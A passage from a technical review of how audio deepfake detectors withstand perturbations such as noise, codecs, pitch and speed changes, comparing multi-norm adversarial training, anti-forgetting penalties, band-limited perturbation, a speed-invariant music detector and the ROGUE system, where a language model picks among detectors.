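In the *DeePen* results, training on one kind of noise usually protects against other kinds too, as it does for images. This fits both the theorem and the frequency account, because different noises disturb many of the same faint cues, and a detector that stops depending on those cues becomes more robust to all of those noises. Overfitting to one type of noise would have the opposite effect.

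Most of the simpler explanations don't fit the losses under autotune either. On MLAAD, training on Gaussian noise caused the largest loss under autotune, but clean accuracy rose by 0.1 points, which doesn't fit a general drop in accuracy. Limited capacity is an unlikely cause because the same network learned all 17 attacks. Forgetting is also unlikely because the original detector had never trained on autotuned clips.

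A threshold shift is harder to rule out. On ASVspoof 2019, the detector trained on Gaussian noise recognised far more of the noisy genuine clips but 5.4 points fewer of the autotuned ones. A single shift of all the scores can't explain both changes, but the scores of autotuned clips might have shifted separately, which only those scores or their EER would show. The 5.4-point loss could also be chance, and *DeePen* doesn't report genuine and fake clips separately for MLAAD, where the losses are larger.

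The frequency account fits part of the pattern. A voice's pitch shows clearly in the strong harmonics at low frequencies, so a detector that had stopped using high frequencies might depend more on pitch, which autotune changes. On MLAAD, training on low-pass filtered audio, which lacks the high frequencies, lowered accuracy under autotune by 13.3 points, while training on high-pass filtered audio, which lacks the low ones, raised it by 0.3.

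But training on amplitude modulation, which changes only the volume, led to a loss of 11.7 points. Training on MP3 compression, which mostly removes high frequencies at low bitrates, led to a loss of 10.0 points on MLAAD but a gain of 3.1 on ASVspoof 2019. The contrast between the two filters is also easy to pick out after seeing all the results, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

Whichever cue is responsible, the loss disappeared when the training data also included autotuned clips. We would expect this if the noise-trained detector had come to depend on pitch only because nothing in its training clips made pitch unreliable.

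## Can one system withstand several attacks without these losses?

No remedy tried so far lets one system withstand several attacks without any loss, but some make the losses much smaller. A trainer can improve the search for the worst attack, perturb only part of the spectrum, build a detector that a particular change can't affect, or combine several detectors. The evidence for better searches comes mainly from images, while researchers have tested the other three remedies on audio.

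### One search across several norms

The "max" strategy runs a separate attack for each norm and compares the results only at the end. Maini and colleagues designed multi steepest descent (MSD) to compare the norms at every step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation $\delta_t$.
2. For each norm $p$, take the step $v_p$ that raises the loss fastest for its size, then pull the result back inside that norm's limit (written $P_p$).
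3. Keep whichever candidate has the highest loss, and start the next step from there.

$$\delta_p = P_p\big(\delta_t + v_p(\delta_t)\big), \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\delta_p} L(\theta, x+\delta_p, y)$$

Suppose a clip has only two samples, and the loss rises by 3 for each unit added to the first and by 1 for each unit added to the second. An L-infinity step of size 1 changes both samples and raises the loss by 4. An L1 step of size 1.5 puts the whole change on the first sample and raises the loss by 4.5, so MSD takes the L1 step. If both slopes were 2, the L-infinity step would raise the loss by 4 and the L1 step by 3, so MSD would take the L-infinity step. The search can switch norms as the gradient changes, but the final perturbation always lies within the limit of at least one norm.

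In the original experiments on CIFAR10, union accuracy under L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks was 47.0% with MSD, 40.6% with "avg" and 34.9% with "max". On MNIST it was 58.4% with MSD, 34.9% with "avg" and 42.1% with "max". MSD was also easier to tune. About 40% of the MNIST settings tried with MSD gave more than 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of those tried with "max" gave more than 40%.

A later comparison by Croce and Hein (2021), *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, found no such advantage. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR10 with nearly the same limits and averaged three runs per method. E-AT, in the last row, is their own method.

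| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

"Max" and MSD perform about equally well here, so the 12-point gap in the earlier CIFAR10 results may be due more to the difficulty of tuning "max" than to a limit on how well it can perform. Joint training roughly doubles the best union accuracy achieved by training against any single attack. But the joint networks are less accurate than the specialists, by 2 to 5 points under L-infinity attacks and by 6 to 11 under L1 attacks, and their clean accuracy is lower too.

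### Training on only the two extreme norms

Extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT) leaves out L2 attacks and relies on a geometric argument. A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary. If no perturbation within the L1 limit crosses it, and none within the L-infinity limit does, then no weighted average of two such perturbations can cross it either. Those averages include every L2 perturbation up to a size of about

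$$\epsilon_2 \approx \sqrt{\epsilon_1\,\epsilon_\infty}$$

With the usual CIFAR10 limits of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L-infinity, this is about 0.61, above the usual L2 limit of 0.5. Neural networks aren't linear, so for them the argument is only a rule of thumb. Croce and Hein tested it by training networks with different pairs of limits that had the same product. The networks had similar robustness to L2 attacks, as the formula predicts.

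E-AT computes one attack per batch, so an epoch took 160 seconds in the reported tests, compared with 306 for MSD and 466 for "max". Ordinary adversarial training on L-infinity attacks took 151 seconds per epoch.

E-AT can also fine-tune an existing network quickly. Three epochs raised the union accuracy of a network trained on L-infinity attacks from 7.7% to 42.2%, almost as high as training from scratch. Fine-tuning reduces some of the original robustness, and in these tests the most robust networks lost the most. The largest network's union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, but its accuracy under L-infinity attacks fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. The starting network must already be robust to some type of attack, since fine-tuning an ordinary network gave poor robustness and low clean accuracy.

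Joint training also helped against some attacks outside the training set. Croce and Hein tested larger networks on eight such attacks, including patches, snow and JPEG compression. Union accuracy was 15.9% after E-AT and 8.6% for the best network trained on a single norm. But under the fog attack, the E-AT network scored 34.8% and the ordinary network 47.3%, so training on several norms didn't remove the weakness to fog that Yin and colleagues found after training on noise.

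### Adding a new attack without forgetting the old ones

A trainer may learn about an attack only after deploying the classifier, and then has to fine-tune without causing forgetting. The penalty that Dai and colleagues add to the loss for this purpose is

$$\lambda \max_{x'} \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2$$

Here $h$ gives the logits and $x'$ ranges over the attacked versions of $x$. If a clean image has logits of 2 and −1 and the worst attacked version has 0.5 and 0.5, the distance is 2.12. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty is 1.06.

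They prove that the difference between a classifier's average losses under two attacks is limited by how far both attacks move its logits, plus a term for sampling error. This explains why the penalty might help, but it doesn't guarantee robustness. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same logits would have the same average loss under both attacks, but it would be useless.

The main experiment on CIFAR10 introduces four attacks in this order: L2, spatial (which shifts parts of the image slightly), L-infinity, and recolouring. In the table, "new attack only" means each stage of fine-tuning uses just the latest attack. "Weighted sampling" also uses the earlier attacks, and draws those with high recent losses more often.

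| Measure | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| L2 accuracy, before and after training on the spatial attack only | 69.7% → 45.5% | 69.8% → 62.2% |
| Spatial accuracy, before and after training on L-infinity only | 54.5% → 11.2% | 61.5% → 47.3% |
| Final union accuracy, new attack only | 2.5% | 19.2% |
| Final union accuracy, weighted sampling | 29.4% | 34.9% |

The penalty slows forgetting, but keeping the old attacks in training helps more. Weighted sampling without the penalty gives a higher final union accuracy than the penalty without old attacks.

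Fine-tuning with "max" and no penalty did slightly better still, at 36.0%. The training times for each stage add up to about 27 hours, both for this method and for weighted sampling with the penalty. The penalty left clean accuracy higher, however, at 87.6% compared with 83.6%. Training from scratch with "max" reached a union accuracy of 37.4% but took 61 hours. On the other two image datasets, training from scratch also gave better results than fine-tuning.

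The penalty helps most before the trainer knows about the new attacks. After the first stage, which used only L2 attacks, union accuracy under all four attacks was 31.3% with the penalty and 1.2% without it. A deployed classifier would be much less exposed while its owner prepared the next round of training. The penalty also doubled the time the first stage took and lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 89.4%.

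Another penalty takes less computation because it uses random noise instead of an attack to produce $x'$. In a network trained on L-infinity attacks, it raised union accuracy across twelve attacks from 1.3% to 8.4% but lowered accuracy under L-infinity attacks from 51.0% to 40.6%. Dai and colleagues also found that noise penalties often lowered union accuracy when used during fine-tuning.

### Which of these methods work for codecs and pitch shift?

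MSD needs a gradient with respect to the perturbation, which an MP3 encoder doesn't provide. It also needs every attack to add a perturbation to the same clip, so that a step under one norm can continue from a step under another, but pitch shift doesn't work by addition. A trainer could imitate MSD without gradients by trying every transformation, keeping the one that raises the loss most, and then trying them all again on the result. But this would produce chains of transformations, which can distort a clip more than any one of them, whereas MSD always keeps the perturbation within at least one attack's limit.

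The geometric argument behind E-AT doesn't apply to these audio transformations either. Averaging a compressed clip with a pitch-shifted one gives two overlapping voices, and robustness to that mixture has no obvious connection to robustness to a third transformation.

The other parts carry over to codecs and filters. Weighted sampling needs only the recent loss under each attack, which a trainer can measure for any of them. The logit penalty needs a clean clip and an altered copy. Training takes gradients with respect to the detector's weights, so the gradients don't have to pass through the codec that made the copy. If the codec has five bitrates, the trainer can compute the penalty for each and use the largest.

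Clean error still rose when Alavi trained with a similar penalty, so audio trainers shouldn't assume that this one protects clean accuracy.

### Perturbing only part of the spectrum

Mel-band adversarial perturbation (Mel-BAP), the training method in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, attacks only the frequencies between 4 and 8 kHz. It has the same aim as F-SAT but changes the detector's input directly, so it doesn't need to rebuild the waveform.

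That input is a mel spectrogram, whose bands get wider at higher frequencies, roughly as human hearing becomes less precise. The detector uses Whisper's encoder with fixed weights, so training changes only the layers after it. PGD takes five steps and may change only about the top 20 of the 80 mel bands, each by at most 0.01. The training loss gives equal weight to the clean and perturbed versions of each clip.

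The paper compares three choices of band, using fake speech from commercial synthesisers that were absent from training:

| Frequencies perturbed in training | Clean EER |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19% |
| 4–8 kHz (Mel-BAP) | 0.91% |
| 0–8 kHz | 1.15% |
| 0–4 kHz | 1.28% |

Mel-BAP improved clean performance, while perturbing the whole spectrum made little difference. The limit applies to each band separately, so perturbing all 80 bands can produce a change with twice the L2 norm of perturbing 20. The size of the perturbation alone can't explain the results, because the low-frequency attack covers fewer bands than the full attack but gave a worse EER. Still, a fairer comparison would also match the total size of the perturbations.

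The comparison reports no EERs under attack, so it can't show whether training on the whole spectrum, which raises clean EER, also increases robustness. It also gives only one figure per setting, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs.

Another test added background noise to the clips and changed their speed and volume. Mel-BAP lowered the EER under these changes from 3.57% to 2.44%, although its training included none of them. Training on the three changes gave a worse EER of 4.68% and raised the clean EER to 2.33%. The paper presents this as evidence that augmentation across the whole signal destroys useful cues.

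That is hard to reconcile with *DeePen*, where training on an ordinary perturbation almost always improved accuracy under it. The augmented detector may have trained on too few clean clips, or its fixed encoder may have made the altered clips hard to learn from, so the result doesn't show that Mel-BAP beats well-tuned augmentation.

An attacker who knows about Mel-BAP can put the whole perturbation below 4 kHz, where the training gave no direct protection. The paper tests this on a larger system that combines Mel-BAP with a module that compresses the encoder's features by an amount that varies by clip. The attack raised this system's EER from 0.53% to 7.93%, while the baseline's rose from 1.19% to 22.10%. Some robustness extends below the trained band, but the test doesn't separate Mel-BAP's effect from the extra module's. The attack used half the perturbation limit used in training, so a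 stronger one would probably do more damage.

### Building in invariance to speed

A detector can also be designed to be unaffected by a perturbation, so that it doesn't have to learn this from examples. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) presents such a design for changes in playback speed, which alter both tempo and pitch.

Many music generators build a waveform by repeatedly increasing the resolution of a compressed version of the sound. This leaves small peaks in the spectrum at frequencies that depend on the generator's design. Playing the track 1.2 times as fast multiplies those frequencies by 1.2, so peaks at 8 and 11.2 kHz move to 9.6 and 13.44 kHz, and a detector that relies on their original positions fails. The peaks move by different distances on a linear frequency axis but by the same distance on a logarithmic one, because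 $\log(1.2f) = \log f + \log 1.2$.

The detector uses this in four steps:

1. Compute a spectrogram and average it over time, which gives a single spectrum for the track.
2. Place the spectrum on a logarithmic axis with 1,920 points per octave. The speed change above moves every peak by 505 points.
3. Subtract a smooth baseline so that only the peaks remain.
4. Slide a learned pattern of peaks along the axis, and base the score on the best match at any position.

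A uniform shift changes where the best match occurs but not how good it is, as long as the peaks stay within the analysed range. The position of the match also gives the size of the speed change. On tracks from Suno v5, a commercial music generator, this estimate was off by only 0.0004 on average.

The table shows results on Suno v5 tracks for this detector and an earlier one that looks for the same peaks on an ordinary axis. Test speeds ranged from 0.7 to 1.4 times the original. The AUC is the probability that a random AI track scores higher than a random genuine one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. F1 also depends on the detector's threshold.

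| Training tracks | Test tracks | Earlier detector, AUC / F1 | Speed-invariant detector, AUC / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 1.000 / 0.998 | 1.000 / 0.998 |
| Unaltered | Speed changed | 0.745 / 0.008 | 0.986 / 0.732 |
| Speed changed | Speed changed | 0.817 / 0.675 | 0.997 / 0.986 |

The AUC of 0.986 without any training on speed changes is good evidence that the design works. But the F1 score of 0.732, with a precision of 0.993, implies that the detector missed about 42% of the altered AI tracks. The altered tracks still mostly scored higher than genuine ones, but many fell below the threshold, probably because the detector analyses only frequencies between 5 and 16 kHz and a speed change pushes some of the peaks out of that range.

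Training on speed-changed tracks fixed most of this. Dugelay and colleagues got their best results under attack by combining their design with augmentation, although they present the design as an alternative to it.

Pitch shifting is harder because its stretching stage weakens the peaks and its resampling stage moves them, and the design compensates only for the movement. On pitch-shifted Suno v5 tracks, the version trained on speed changes had an AUC of 0.963 but an F1 of 0.279, which implies it caught only about one AI track in six. Dugelay and colleagues suggest choosing a new threshold or retraining on pitch-shifted tracks.

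The experiments didn't test equalisation, codecs or dynamic range compression, which evens out loud and quiet passages. The detector needs retraining for each music generator because each leaves different peaks, but this takes less than five minutes on a consumer graphics card. The experiments used only music. A speech detector could use the same method only if its cues kept their pattern when the audio's speed changed.

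### Choosing among several detectors

ROGUE, the system in *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection*, uses a language model to choose among a fixed set of detectors. Tramèr and Boneh suggested a similar approach for images, sending each one to a suitable specialist model.

The language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, receives basic information about a clip and chooses a tool to run on it. The tools range from simple checks of the file to AASIST, RawGAT-ST and two detectors based on large speech models. After each result, the model either runs another tool or gives a verdict. It earns a reward for a correct verdict, minus a penalty for running tools that need a lot of computation.

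A second program, the perturbation agent, decides which of 15 audio transformations to use in training. For each clip it samples several, finds the one that gives the lowest reward, and adds to that transformation's tally $A_i$. After each batch it sets the sampling weights to

$$W_i = \frac{\exp(A_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(A_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the agent concentrates on the worst transformations. With tallies of 3, 2 and 1 and $\tau = 1$, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. Weights proportional to the tallies would be 50%, 33% and 17%. Training changes how the language model selects and combines the tools, but it doesn't retrain the detectors.

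ROGUE averaged 0.91 accuracy across the 15 transformations, compared with 0.89 for the best single detector and 0.88 for the same kind of system trained without the perturbation agent. The gains came almost entirely from five transformations, because the detectors already scored at least 0.93 on the other ten.

| Transformation | Best single detector | ROGUE |
|---|---|---|
| EnCodec compression | 0.61 | 0.67 |
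| Opus compression | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Pitch shift | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Time stretch | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Lower bit depth | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The middle column shows the best of the four detectors for each row, and ROGUE does better than that, so it must gain something by combining results. But it still gets about a third of EnCodec clips wrong, and guessing would score 0.5 because half of the test clips are fake. If every available detector is unreliable on a codec, choosing between them can help only a little. Adding a detector trained on compressed speech might help more, given the gains that Li and colleagues found from fine-tuning on codecs.

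When the researchers left each transformation out of training in turn, leaving out EnCodec hurt performance the most, and leaving out bit-depth reduction made no difference. Training with the full set gave an average of 0.74. This matches ROGUE's mean over the five transformations in the table, which suggests that this test covers only the hard cases.

The paper's main result is 0.91, but its analysis of the system's four stages gives an average of 0.95 across all transformations, with no explanation for the difference. In that analysis, the two detectors based on large speech models scored 0.92 by themselves, so the simpler tools added at most 0.03.

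On unaltered clips from eight other datasets, ROGUE scored 0.95 on average. It did better than the strongest of its tools that the paper tested separately, which scored 0.90, but worse than the two best single detectors, which scored 0.97 and weren't among its tools. The paper doesn't test optimised attacks, such as those aimed at the language model's choices.

### What does a practitioner give up?

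The table compares the costs in the published tests. They come from different data and attacks, so they don't rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Extra work | Accuracy given up | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on several norms | From almost none (E-AT) to three times the training time ("max") | Up to 11 points under one attack, compared with a specialist (images) | Attacks outside the training set |
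| Mel-BAP | About 115% more training time | None measured on clean speech | Attacks below 4 kHz |
| Speed-invariant design | A new design for each kind of transformation | At most 0.7 points of F1 on unaltered music | Pitch shift, and untested codecs |
| ROGUE | Several detectors and a language model for each clip | 2 points on unaltered speech, compared with the best single detector | Codecs |

Joint training means giving up the best possible result against any one attack. This is a reasonable tradeoff if attackers can choose freely among attacks, but a poor one if nearly all the harm comes from a single codec on one phone network. The training team also has to keep every old attack working so that later rounds can include it. For ordinary audio processing, the list of attacks can be short, as the nine perturbations chosen from *DeePen* showed.

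Mel-BAP adds no computation when the finished detector runs, but whoever trains the detector has to guess which frequencies contain the fragile cues. Traditional phone calls carry almost no sound above 4 kHz, so protecting higher frequencies can do little for a detector that screens those calls.

A speed-invariant detector ignores absolute frequency and accepts a match at any position, so a genuine track is more likely to resemble the pattern by chance. This did little harm for music because the generators leave several peaks with fixed spacing. The harm could be greater for a detector whose cues are simpler or less regular.

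Using ROGUE means giving up speed and some predictability. A bank that screens live calls may not have time to run several detectors and a language model in turn. The verdict also depends on the language model, and the results with two other models differed by up to 6 points on individual transformations. Changing the language model therefore calls for a complete re-test, even if the detectors stay the same.
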